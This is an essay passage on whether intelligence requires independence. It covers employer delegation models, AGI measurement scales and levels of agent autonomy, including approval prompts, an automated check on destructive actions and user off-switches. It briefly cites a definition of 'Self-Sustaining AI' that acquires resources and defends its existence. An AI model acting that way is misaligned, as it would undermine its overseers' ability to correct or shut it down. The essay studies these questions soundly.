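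Four years earlier, he had described something closer to joint decision-making. Relihan reports in *Steve Jobs talks consultants, hiring, and leaving Apple in unearthed 1992 talk* that eight people at NeXT, Jobs's computer company at the time, made its most critical decisions and worked on the really important ones until they all agreed. Jobs couldn't remember ever insisting on something because he was the chief executive, but he admitted that a handful of times he had told someone "we don't see eye-to-eye, and you're off the team". His staff had a real share in choosing the company's goals, but he could remove people who disagreed with him.

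In *Agenty AGI* (Bayesian Investor, 2022), the blogger Peter McCluskey gives a more detailed case for letting employees make decisions. He imagines founding a company, Peter's Paleo Pizza, and hiring cooks who follow his recipe exactly. He thinks he could control every policy he cared about until the company had a few hundred employees, although by then supervision would take most of his attention. With thousands, he would have to delegate. He would no longer want to give detailed instructions about whom to hire, and he would want his staff to have their own sense of how to balance taste against health.

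The pizza company example supports the premise that employers want their staff to make decisions, but it also shows that they may want this simply because they are short of time. A cook who follows the recipe in her first year may plan the menu in her tenth without having become more intelligent. An owner who never got tired could keep making every decision himself, and his cooks would be no less intelligent.

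In 2005, Nilsson suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he proposes measuring progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, calls this even more demanding than Goertzel's test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. This ranking fits the feeling that holding down a job takes more than answering questions set by someone else, which is mostly what students do.

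The jobs differ widely, though, in *discretion*, the range of decisions an employer leaves to the worker. The examples on Nilsson's lecture slides include a computer programmer, a financial examiner, a receptionist and a housekeeping cleaner. A cleaner has to choose how to treat an unfamiliar stain, but someone else decides which rooms she cleans. A machine could therefore do well on part of the test with little discretion, and none of these jobs normally comes with final authority.

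### Instructions that leave nothing to decide

A defender of the argument can appeal to the limits of instructions rather than to what employers want. Instructions complete enough to need no judgement would amount to doing the work. For example, a publisher who wanted a novel translated into English without leaving the translator any room for judgement would have to specify every word of the English text. He would then need only a typist, because he would have translated the novel himself.

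Employers can't foresee and write instructions for everything that will come up. *How Organizations Behave* (Gibbons, 2003) draws on the economist Oliver Williamson for the observation that formal contracts are typically incomplete. Firms nevertheless work well, which puzzled Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI research. Simon (1991) asked why employees not only accept orders but also show initiative and serve the firm's interests in the decisions it delegates to them. Trade unions use employers' dependence on this initiative when they organize a "work-to-rule", in which employees follow the rulebook to the letter and do nothing beyond it. The work can slow to a crawl without anyone disobeying an order.

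The defence is right that anyone who contributes intelligence to a task makes choices that the instructions left open. Like Turing's remarks on initiative, this supports requiring only some choice of means. The translator contributes intelligence even though she did not choose the novel and the publisher can reject her manuscript.

Even that conclusion needs some care. Complete instructions amount to doing the work if they list the results, as the publisher's would list the words of the translation. But if they give a procedure for finding results that their writer doesn't know, most of the work is still to be done. A child can follow the method of long division without exercising any judgement, yet the teacher who taught it has not done the child's sums. The programmers of a chess engine could not even have found its moves themselves, although their program fixes what the processor does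 at each step.

People have told the engine exactly what to do in the sense that it follows their program, but in another sense they have told it almost nothing. The defence works only if "being told what to do" has the second sense. If following a program counted as being told what to do, every computer would fail the criterion automatically, however well it solved problems that its programmers could not.

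### Who fills the gaps

Also, the employer can fill the gaps in a contract instead of the employee, as in Simon's own model of employment. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951), the buyer in a sales contract pays for a specific piece of work, while the worker in an employment contract accepts the employer's authority, within limits, in return for a wage. The employer can then wait to see what the business needs before deciding which task the worker should do.

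In *Use and Abuse of Authority*, Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012) turned this model into a laboratory game. The employer offers the worker either a fixed task or an employment contract. After they sign, both learn which of two equally likely business conditions they are in. In the first, task 1 brings in 160 points and costs the worker nothing, while task 2 brings in 80 and costs her 40. In the second, task 1 brings in 30, while task 2 brings in 200 and again costs her 40.

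A contract that fixes task 1 in advance produces 160 or 30 points after costs, an average of 95. A contract that fixes task 2 produces 40 or 160, an average of 100. An employer who chooses the task after learning the conditions can get 160 every time. All the extra value comes from the employer's decision, and the worker does what he asks. Simon's model therefore gives employers a reason to hire people even if they don't want them to make any decisions.

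A worker who accepts authority risks being given a third task, which always earns the employer 30 points more than the best alternative but costs the worker 130. When players could not recognise each other from one round to the next, employers demanded this task about half the time. Workers grew wary, and the share of employment contracts settled at about 40 percent. When players could recognise each other, far fewer employers abused their power, and employment contracts made up more than 80 percent of the total.

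The game leaves out expertise, since the employer can see for himself which task is best. It therefore can't show what a firm wants from an engineer who knows things her manager doesn't. But it does show that if contracts leave decisions open, it doesn't follow that employers want employees to make them. That conclusion needs a further premise about who knows more.

Simon's model also rules out reading "deciding independently" as having final authority. On that reading, the argument would contradict itself, because its examples of intelligence are employees, who work under someone else's authority. That authority has limits. German law, as Bartling and colleagues note, lets an employer determine the content, place and time of the work, but only fairly and within the terms of the contract and other rules. An employee can refuse an order that goes beyond those limits, and she can resign, but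 neither right gives her final authority over how the firm uses her work.

### When it pays to let an expert decide

An expert usually knows more than the person who hires her. Economists have a standard way of working out when an employer should let the expert decide, in which her aims can vary while her knowledge stays fixed. It starts from a model of advice that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) compares taking advice with delegating the decision, and *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani 2000) works through a version simple enough to follow by hand.

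Imagine a firm that has to decide how large a factory to build, on a scale from 0 to 1.

- *x* is the right size for the firm. Every size from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The engineer knows *x*, and the employer does not.
- *a* is the size that the firm builds.
- The employer's loss is (*a* − *x*)², so a large mistake costs much more than a small one.
- The engineer's loss is (*a* − (*x* + *b*))². She would like the factory to be larger than the right size by *b*, which is her bias.

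If the employer decides alone, his best choice is a factory of size 0.5, and he loses 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. If he delegates, the engineer builds *x* + *b*, which is always *b* away from the size he wants, so he loses *b*². With a bias of 0.1, that loss is 0.010, so delegating is much better than deciding alone.

Taking advice is more complicated, because the engineer has a reason to exaggerate. If the employer believed her exact figures, she would report *x* + 0.1. He knows this and would discount her reports, and she would exaggerate further to make up for it. He can believe her only if she speaks in rough terms, such as "small" and "large", and the dividing line between them has to fall where she has no reason to lie.

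With a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. The employer builds in the middle of whichever range she reports, at 0.15 if she says "below 0.3" and at 0.65 if she says "above 0.3". When the right size is exactly 0.3, she would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she doesn't mind which he builds. She prefers 0.15 for anything smaller and 0.65 for anything larger, so she does best by telling the truth. A range of length *L* adds *L*³/12 to the employer's average loss, which makes the total (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, three times the loss from delegating.

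She can't be more precise than this. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4 here, so three ranges would need a scale longer than 1.2. With a bias of 0.01, she could credibly distinguish seven ranges. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, says a key message of Crawford and Sobel's work is that advice can convey more information when the two sides' preferences are closer.

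With a bias of 0.3, she can convey nothing, because even two ranges would have to differ in length by 1.2, more than the whole scale. The employer therefore ignores her and loses 0.083, the same as if he had decided alone. Delegating is now slightly worse, with a loss of 0.3², or 0.090.

The employer can do better than with any of these options by letting the engineer choose any size up to a limit of 1 − *b*. With a bias of 0.3, she may build nothing larger than 0.7, which limits her overbuilding but leaves her free to use her knowledge when the right size is small. The loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, which is 0.054 for this bias.

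| Employer's average loss | No bias | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.27 | Bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Takes advice | 0 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Delegates | 0 | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| Delegates up to a limit | 0 | 0.009 | 0.047 | 0.054 |

The engineer knows the right answer in every column, and only her aims change. If the employer is choosing between letting her decide freely and deciding alone, the employer should let her decide when her bias is 0.1 and decide alone when it is 0.3. Someone who judged her intelligence by how much discretion she deserved would have to say that she was less intelligent with the larger bias.

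The same method can rank two people in the wrong order. Suppose a second engineer shares the employer's aims exactly but can tell only whether the right size is above or below 0.5. She would build at 0.25 or 0.75, and the employer would lose about 0.021. He would do far better to leave the decision to her than to the first engineer with a bias of 0.3, even if he limited the first engineer's choices, although the first engineer knows everything she knows and more. Knowledge of the right answer is a crude stand-in for intelligence, but whatever the details, how much discretion is worth granting depends on shared aims as well as ability.

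The column without bias matters most for the hiring argument. When the engineer wants exactly what the employer wants, he can believe everything she says, so her ability is fully useful to him whether she decides or only advises. With a bias of 0.1, delegating beats advice because disagreement has made her advice vague, not because she thinks better when she is in charge.

When her bias is 0.27, her advice is useless to the employer, but he still does better by letting her decide than by deciding alone. An observer who saw only her advice would think she had nothing to contribute.

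Dessein reached a similar result under more general assumptions. An employer should delegate to a better-informed expert instead of asking for her advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the employer's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the employer worse off unless the conflict is extreme. These results are perhaps the best reason in the economics of delegation for giving an expert final authority. But the benefit comes from the employer's promise not to interfere, which removes the expert's reason to slant her proposals without making her any more able.

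The case for delegating also depends on the model's assumptions. The standard model treats the expert's knowledge as given, but real experts choose what to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2016), in a draft of the article later published as *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, let the expert make that choice. An expert with the power to decide investigates only what matters to himself, while one who has to persuade the decision-maker also learns what matters to her. In their model, the decision-maker always prefers taking advice to delegating. The standard model also ignores the employer's time, which was McCluskey's whole reason for delegating. Including it would favour delegation again, but that reason has just as little to do with how intelligent the expert is.

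### Worth hiring and intelligent

Firms also pay for advice from people who don't make the decisions. A company may hire a barrister to say whether it will win a case, or a geologist to say where the oil is, and keep the decision for itself. Jobs disliked consultants because, as he said in the 1992 talk, people who make recommendations without staying to see the results learn only a fraction of what they could. That fits what Sutton says about learning from action. It is a reason to expect better judgement from someone who has lived with her mistakes, but it doesn't make a consultant's good advice less intelligent.

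Whether someone is advising or deciding can depend entirely on the listener. Ottaviani points out that a naive investor who follows a financial adviser's recommendation to the letter has in effect delegated the decision to the adviser. Another client may think over the same recommendation and buy something else, although the adviser has done the same thinking for both clients.

People may also be worth hiring for something other than intelligence. In *High Agency Matters*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2025) compares two colleagues, one brilliant but inclined to wait for detailed directions, and one less gifted on paper who teaches herself new tools and fixes problems before anyone asks. He considers the second far more valuable over time, and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that agency is more powerful and scarcer than intelligence. Osmani's evidence is mostly anecdotes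 and other people's maxims, so he may be wrong about which colleague is worth more. But the comparison makes sense to anyone who has worked in an office, and it wouldn't if intelligence consisted of deciding independently, because the first colleague could not then be brilliant.

McCluskey similarly separates intelligence from agency in machines. He considers the slogan "The smart part is not the agent-y part" mostly correct, at least when agency means having goals that cover many subjects and long periods. So although his pizza company example explains well why employers delegate, he doesn't draw the hiring argument's conclusion from it.

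Employers may hire people for their intelligence and want decisions from them, but it doesn't follow that intelligence consists in making decisions. It may instead be something people use to make them. Similarly, we hire lifeguards for their swimming because we want them to rescue people, but swimming doesn't consist in rescuing people, and a lifeguard who spends a calm summer in her chair can still swim. Psychologists have measured how well ability predicts performance at work, but that makes performance at most a sign of intelligence.

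Intelligence is more closely connected to decisions than swimming is to rescues, because thinking itself involves choices, as in Turing's example of the proof. But a person who only ever gives advice also makes many such choices.

The last step of the argument is about systems that need to be told what to do. If a system needs a separate instruction for every step, it contributes no judgement, and nobody would hire such a person for her intelligence. But a system that needs someone to give it a goal is in the same position as most new employees. Nilsson's test doesn't penalise it for that, because an employer assigns the work in most of the jobs on his list. Researchers who now test AI systems on paid work also assign the tasks.

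An expert who speaks only when asked cannot so easily satisfy one part of Jobs's remark. He wanted people to "figure out what to do", which includes noticing problems that nobody has mentioned. An employer who relies on this expert has to know which questions to ask her, and he will not think to ask about the file on the next desk if he has no idea that it contains an error.

We could find out what she lacks by asking her a broader question, such as "What in this office most needs attention?" If she looks around and points to the file, she had the ability to find the problem all along, and a single standing request would be enough to make her useful in the way Jobs wanted. If she has no idea how to begin, she lacks an ability that employers value highly. Her silence would then be a symptom of limited intelligence, as the hiring argument supposes, but only because she could not have answered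 the question when asked.

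## The view that intelligence is an ability that needs no independence

On the opposing view, intelligence is what a person or system can do when asked, no matter who asks, so something that never acts unasked can still be fully intelligent. The expert was just as intelligent before anyone asked her about the rest of the office. This view fits psychological testing well, and several recent scales for AI are based on the same idea. But answering a hard question takes many decisions, and supporters have to explain why those decisions don't undermine the view.

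### Best performance and usual performance

Someone who takes an intelligence test has almost no say in what happens, because the examiner picks the task, sets the goal and decides when to stop. In one common task, the examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats them backwards. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of methods for testing AI systems, quotes a definition of general intelligence that fits such tests: "quickness and quality of response to all cognitive tasks".

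The survey treats tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, qualities that researchers infer from performance because they can't observe them directly. Reversing a string of digits matters little in itself, but people who do it well tend to do well on other memory tests too. Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from many such patterns, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this approach over the past three decades. Independence is not one of the theory's broad abilities.

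Intelligence tests are designed to measure what psychologists call *maximal performance*, the best a person can do when she knows what the task is and tries hard. *Typical performance* is what she does on ordinary days, when she decides for herself how much effort to make. Personality questionnaires are designed to measure this, by asking such things as whether people usually finish what they start. The American psychologist Lee Cronbach popularized the distinction in a 1949 textbook.

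The gap between the two can be large. Suppose the expert finds 95 percent of the errors in any file people hand her, but they hand her only one file in twenty. If the errors are spread evenly, she catches 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 percent, of the office's errors. A colleague who finds only 60 percent but goes through every file catches more than twelve times as many. Their employer might well pay the colleague more, but if one file mattered more than all the rest, he would take it to the expert.

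A person's test score can fall below their best but cannot exceed it. A bored or frightened child may score far below her ability, but nobody repeats nine random digits backwards without being able to do so. Good results are therefore better evidence of ability than bad results are of its absence. On this view, the expert's silence is not evidence of a lack of ability, because nobody has asked the expert anything.

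*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction for machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper measures what a system can do, and not its propensities, which are what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. It says researchers should measure propensities too, because they affect whether a system is safe and reliable, but it doesn't treat them as abilities. Starting work unasked would presumably be a propensity.

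### Intelligence that other people direct

Some supporters of the view compare a language model to a forklift. A person who could never lift 300 kilograms can move that weight with a forklift, which supplies the strength while the driver decides what to lift. Similarly, a language model supplies the ability to solve problems, and its user supplies the purpose. People can write almost any question as a text to be continued, so a model that predicts text well enough could answer it without wanting anything. Supporters conclude that intelligence and agency are independent of each other.

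The comparison dates from 2023, when nearly all the computing power used to train a model went into prediction. Developers have since put much more into rewarding the results of a model's own actions. The newest models are therefore less like forklifts, though people still choose most of the models' tasks.

Critics reply that intelligence and agency are *logically* independent but not *statistically* independent. They accept that something could have a lot of one and little of the other without contradiction, but they think that knowing how much a thing has of one helps us predict how much it has of the other.

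The statistical claim is hard to settle by counting examples. Suppose someone scores intelligence and agency out of 10, giving an ant 1 and 5, a bare language model 7 and 1, and a person 8 and 8. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.05, almost zero. Adding a rock, with 0 for both, raises the correlation to 0.44 without revealing anything about minds. The correlation therefore means little without a way to decide which things belong in the sample.

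The critics have a better argument based on how people build these systems. Training a system on varied and difficult tasks tends to give it both a good picture of the world and a habit of pursuing goals. A system trained only to predict is easy to turn into an agent with a harness, and competition encourages developers to do so. If the critics are right, most highly intelligent systems will also have agency, which would make agency a sign of intelligence but not a defining criterion.

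The forklift comparison also raises the question of where the intelligence is. If strength means what one can get done, the driver and the forklift are strong together, and by the same reasoning a model and its user are intelligent together. One way to divide the credit is to see how the results change with a different user. A forklift can lift the same load whoever drives it, but the quality of a model's work can depend a good deal on who uses it. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it made better pictures than most people can draw. The paper added that in practice it might be only "Competent", one level lower, because most users couldn't write the prompts that brought out its best work. Some skilled users sold their prompts in online marketplaces.

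Supporters of the view would rate the system on the best prompts, just as a fair examiner tests a child in the child's best language. That is reasonable only if the prompts don't contain the answer. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The questioner was doing the arithmetic, and Hans was watching for tiny movements that showed him when to stop. So "whoever does the asking" has to include people who don't know the answer. A chess engine passes this test because it finds moves that none of its users could have.

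Burnell and colleagues face a similar difficulty with harnesses. They recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, but admit this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Their partial solution is to give the people in the comparison group the same tools.

### Scales that leave independence out

Morris and colleagues give AI systems two ratings. *Performance* is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it does that well. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The chess engine Stockfish is superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue "Exceptional" and record its narrowness separately,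 whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives it a very low score because it can do only one thing. Shane Legg co-wrote both papers.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from ability. They write that greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but designers and users decide which level a system gets. A system could be an AGI even if people chose not to let it operate autonomously.

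The paper's principle of judging systems on their potential leads to the same conclusion. A machine that could do people's jobs would qualify even if the law kept it out of every workplace. By that reasoning, an expert whose employer lets her speak only when asked a question is no less intelligent, though she has fewer opportunities to show it.

Morris and colleagues also count knowing when to ask a person for help as an ability that general intelligence requires. This is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence means managing alone. For example, a junior doctor who calls a senior colleague at the right moment shows better judgement than one who carries on without help.

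*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI agents, reports that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* criticizes these levels for classifying systems as either "narrow" or "general", when systems can differ in breadth by degrees. Accepting this objection would change how breadth is graded, but it wouldn't make independence a criterion.

Some definitions do include independence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues object that some intelligent work has no clear economic value, and that a system has to be in use before it produces economic value. They don't comment on the words "highly autonomous", which would disqualify a machine that could do all economically valuable work but acted only when instructed.

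*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) relies more directly on psychological testing. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to measure ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percent of the total score. These abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. In October 2025, GPT-4 received a score of 27 percent and GPT-5 received 57 percent. Both models scored zero for storing new information in long-term memory.

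None of the points are for choosing one's own goals. Planning is worth 1 percent, and Hendrycks and colleagues define it as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. The word "unprompted" appears in one of the memory tests, which checks whether a system keeps applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder. A secretary who keeps using the new layout her manager requested last week passes that test, but she is still following his request.

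Hendrycks and colleagues define independent kinds of AI separately from AGI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development and produce much more advanced systems without human input. They say that some of the types of AI on their list can arrive before or after AGI, so a machine could score 100 percent without being able to keep itself running, or keep itself running with a much lower score.

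The total depends on how one combines the scores for the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent and still be badly impaired if it had no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* tries different ways of combining the scores, since a severe weakness in one ability can limit the others. With an ordinary average, GPT-5 gets 57 percent. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give it zero because its memory score is zero. But no method of averaging can give a system credit for independence if none of the ten scores measures it.

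Burnell and colleagues divide intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, they propose reporting what percentage of adults a system outperforms, based on a representative sample of people who have at least finished secondary school. Like Morris and colleagues, they judge systems on what they accomplish rather than how they accomplish it. The concept has changed since 2001, when Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. The book described such systems as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control". Legg is also an author of Burnell and colleagues' 2026 paper, which still includes self-understanding in its list of abilities but does not include autonomous self-control under that name.

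*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), by contrast, makes independence a requirement for AGI. It rates a system in each area by its worst result on any set of tests, and reserves the label "AGI" for systems that keep improving themselves autonomously across many kinds of test. By that standard, the best problem-solver in the world would not qualify as AGI if engineers had to make all its improvements.

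People who agree to leave independence out of the definition can still disagree about which machines are generally intelligent. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied five families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, definitions based only on task performance supported the claim, but the psychological tests and the levels of Morris and colleagues did not. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so others might score them differently.

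These scales show that researchers can measure much of what people call intelligence without asking who set the task. They don't show that independence is irrelevant to the concept, because their designers chose what to measure, partly for practical reasons. Two of the three scales that leave out independence, by Morris and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues, come from Google DeepMind and share three authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

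### Decisions inside an answer

A critic can argue that these researchers leave independence out of intelligence as a whole but include it in the component abilities. Someone who reads a scan has to decide which shadow matters, which measurement to check and when she has seen enough. Burnell and colleagues list several similar abilities, including focusing on relevant information, noticing one's own errors, choosing between competing responses, and knowing when to stop studying something already learned. They also distinguish producing an output well from deciding which output to produce. If intelligence consists largely of abilities to decide, it seems odd to say that it needs no independence.

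Supporters can reply that all of these are choices of means within a task that someone else has set. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, points out that engineers originally used "autonomous" for little more than this. On conveyor belts and robot assembly lines, designers had fixed both the goals and the steps. Systems became "autonomous" as they gained flexibility about the means, while people still set their goals and rules. So supporters can accept that intelligence requires some choice of means but deny that it requires more. This concession brings them close to what Turing said about proofs.

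Burnell and colleagues' list includes the ability to set and maintain goals. Much of this is breaking a problem into smaller ones, though it sounds like choosing one's own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of planning a 14-day trip with seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest, where a travel day counts for both cities. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities. A good solver sets herself the goal of deciding which city comes in the middle. It has to be London, so the trip starts in Reykjavik, continues to London on day 7 and reaches Bucharest on day 10. The solver chose the smaller goal herself, but only as a means to planning the trip, and she would have dropped it if it hadn't helped.

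Vague requests are harder for supporters to deal with. If a client says only "plan me a good holiday", somebody has to decide what would make it good, and the planner's decision may shape the result more than anything she does afterwards. A skilled planner finds out what the client likes, or asks whether he would rather rest or see museums. The supporters' reply still holds here, because working out another person's goal is different from choosing one. But if the client has no idea what he wants, the planner has to choose a goal for him or suggest several.

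Supporters can accept that the ability to choose goals may well be part of intelligence. A planner who can suggest three sensible aims for a holiday when a client asks has that ability, but it doesn't follow that she must set goals for herself to be intelligent. The two views are closest on this point, since people on both sides would think less of an expert who had no idea what was worth doing. They disagree about an expert who knows what is worth doing but waits to be asked.

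Noticing things is a harder case, because a question can reveal what the person is supposed to notice. An examiner who asks "Is there a child about to step into the road?" has not tested whether a driver would have seen her. Burnell and colleagues count noticing as an ability too, and describe it as attention that new events can attract without a deliberate search. Testers can measure it without giving the answer away. Learner drivers in Britain watch film clips and click when they see a hazard developing, and nobody tells them when to expect one. The examiner sets the task in advance, but the driver carries it out unsupervised for the length of a clip. A test of ability therefore sometimes has to allow a little independence to measure that ability.

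The reply is weakest when an ability and a habit are hard to tell apart. Burnell and colleagues treat noticing errors as an ability but a system's typical problem-solving strategies as a propensity. If a system finds its mistakes whenever someone tells it to check, but never checks otherwise, then judged by its best performance it is good at finding mistakes. But the person who reminds it supplies some of the judgement, rather as Hans's questioners supplied the arithmetic. A fair test would therefore omit the reminder and measure whether the system checks its work when checking is clearly needed.

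### Agency without intelligence

The forklift comparison describes intelligence without agency. The philosopher Luciano Floridi sees AI as the reverse, agency without intelligence. In his view, engineers have built machines that can complete tasks without needing any intelligence. If both combinations are possible, then neither intelligence nor agency requires the other.

People make both claims about language models, but the same model can't be both an intelligent non-agent and an unintelligent agent unless the claims use those words in different senses. In the forklift comparison, intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and an agent has purposes of its own. Floridi requires less for agency, which he attributes to machines that interact successfully with their surroundings, and more for intelligence, because he thinks success at a task isn't enough. Rehak denies that current AI systems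 have agency, because he thinks it requires an intention of one's own, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility.

A fair comparison of intelligence and agency has to keep the meaning of each fixed. If agency means only selecting actions that affect one's surroundings, a thermostat has agency with almost no intelligence. But it is hard to find anything that solves many kinds of problem without selecting actions, since even a language model selects the words of its answer. In this sense, intelligence may require agency. If agency means choosing one's own goals, the two are much easier to separate in both directions. A two-year-old who decides to fill her father's shoes with sand has chosen her own goal, but the expert, who has chosen no goals that day, is far better at solving problems.

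## The view that independence is granted by others

The two-year-old chose her own goal, but she can pursue it only until her father comes back, so how much she does on her own depends on him as well as on her. Several writers on AI describe machines in a similar way. On this third view, independence is largely a relation between a system and those with authority over it, whereas intelligence is a capacity of the system itself. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a baby, even if nothing about the woman herself has changed. If a machine can become independent in the same way, independence is a poor defining criterion of intelligence.

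### One model, two settings

Suppose a language model can edit files and run commands on an office computer. On Monday, its harness makes it wait for a person to approve each action. On Tuesday, someone changes a setting and it no longer has to wait. The model, its tools, its memory and its task are the same on both days. (They have to be, because a better harness can raise a model's scores.)

Suppose a model can act only under supervision on Monday, and on Tuesday someone changes a setting so that it can act unsupervised. If the model is intelligent on Tuesday, it is hard to deny that it was intelligent on Monday, so unsupervised execution can't be necessary for intelligence. The argument assumes only that changing the setting neither creates nor destroys intelligence. Someone who rejects that assumption would have to accept that changing a setting can make a machine intelligent.

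Something close to this happened in August 2026 with Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on the AI company Anthropic's Claude language models. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most plans would stop asking users to approve each action from August 14. Users had been approving 97 percent of these requests. If they refused the other 3 percent at random, a session with 20 requests would have a 54 percent chance of containing no refusals. In a session without refusals, the approvals delayed the model's work without changing what it did.

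The model didn't gain final authority, though, because an automated check now blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, and users can still stop the work. Users had also been much stricter about plans than about single actions, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

### One request, five roles

There are many settings between Monday's and Tuesday's. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang distinguish five levels by the user's role. They imagine a single agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks it how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

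1. *Operator.* The user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when she opens a search engine, summarises a report when she asks, and offers code when she starts to analyse a dataset.
2. *Collaborator.* The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. She gives it the reading and keeps the data analysis for herself. When it can't get past a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. She can take over any of its work.
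3. *Consultant.* The agent does the planning and the work, but it asks her which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over.
4. *Approver.* The agent shows her its plan only for information, and it picks the datasets itself. It contacts her when it needs a password, or to confirm that she wants a casual report in bullet points.
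5. *Observer.* The agent produces the whole report, with code and figures, by itself. She can read a log of what it is doing and press an emergency off-switch, but she can't give it any advice.

The agent is equally able at all five levels. With an operator, it may be able to plan the whole project but still leave the planning to her. A much weaker agent could work at the observer level if its task were simple enough. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also give reasons for choosing less autonomy than the agent could handle. For example, someone learning a language gains little from an agent that does all her translations.

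The scale mostly measures unsupervised execution, and also how far the user lets the agent choose the means. It doesn't measure choice of goals, since the user makes the same request at every level. Even a user who only observes can switch the agent off. The scale therefore gives good support to the view that others grant unsupervised execution and the choice of means, but it leaves open whether they also grant the ability to choose goals.

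*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents already in use, applies a similar scale and finds that autonomy can vary greatly within one product. Ordinary chat is at the lowest level, while a "deep research" mode, in which the assistant carries out a longer investigation, is at one of the top three. On some business platforms, a person works closely with an AI assistant to design an agent, which then starts work whenever an email arrives, with nobody involved. These cases are less clear-cut than the imaginary office, because different modes may also have different tools.

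*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes a way to estimate an agent's autonomy without running it, by inspecting the code around the model to score what the agent can affect and how people oversee it. This would make little sense if autonomy were entirely inside the model. Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a useful first step but point out that it misses what users and agents do once they start working together.

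### Nobody to answer to

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a September 2026 paper by João Dias Ferreira, defines autonomy as the absence of anyone with authority over the system, which separates it more sharply from a machine's abilities. He calls this authority a *mandate*. It states what an agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. He calls an agent under a mandate "delegated".

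By this definition, the office model is delegated on both days, because it works for the office with or without the approvals. If the office gave up its mandate while the model was writing a line of code, the model would immediately become autonomous, even if it finished the line as it would have anyway.

Ferreira distinguishes holding an agent's mandate from owning the agent. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, but the agent may work for someone else. For example, a software company might operate an agent whose mandate belongs to a customer. Even an autonomous agent, whose work nobody directs, has an owner who can shut it down.

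Ferreira's definition makes autonomy a relation by stipulation. The paper is a work of theory with no experiments, and other writers can still use the word for an ability. But it does establish that final authority, at least, cannot be part of a capacity, because nobody could discover whether an agent has a mandate by examining its reasoning.

### Where the system ends

Agency may depend on the observer as well as on those in authority. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) sort Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions for agency into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having goals, and adjusting behaviour to pursue them. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on the observer's choices, which they call a *reference frame*.

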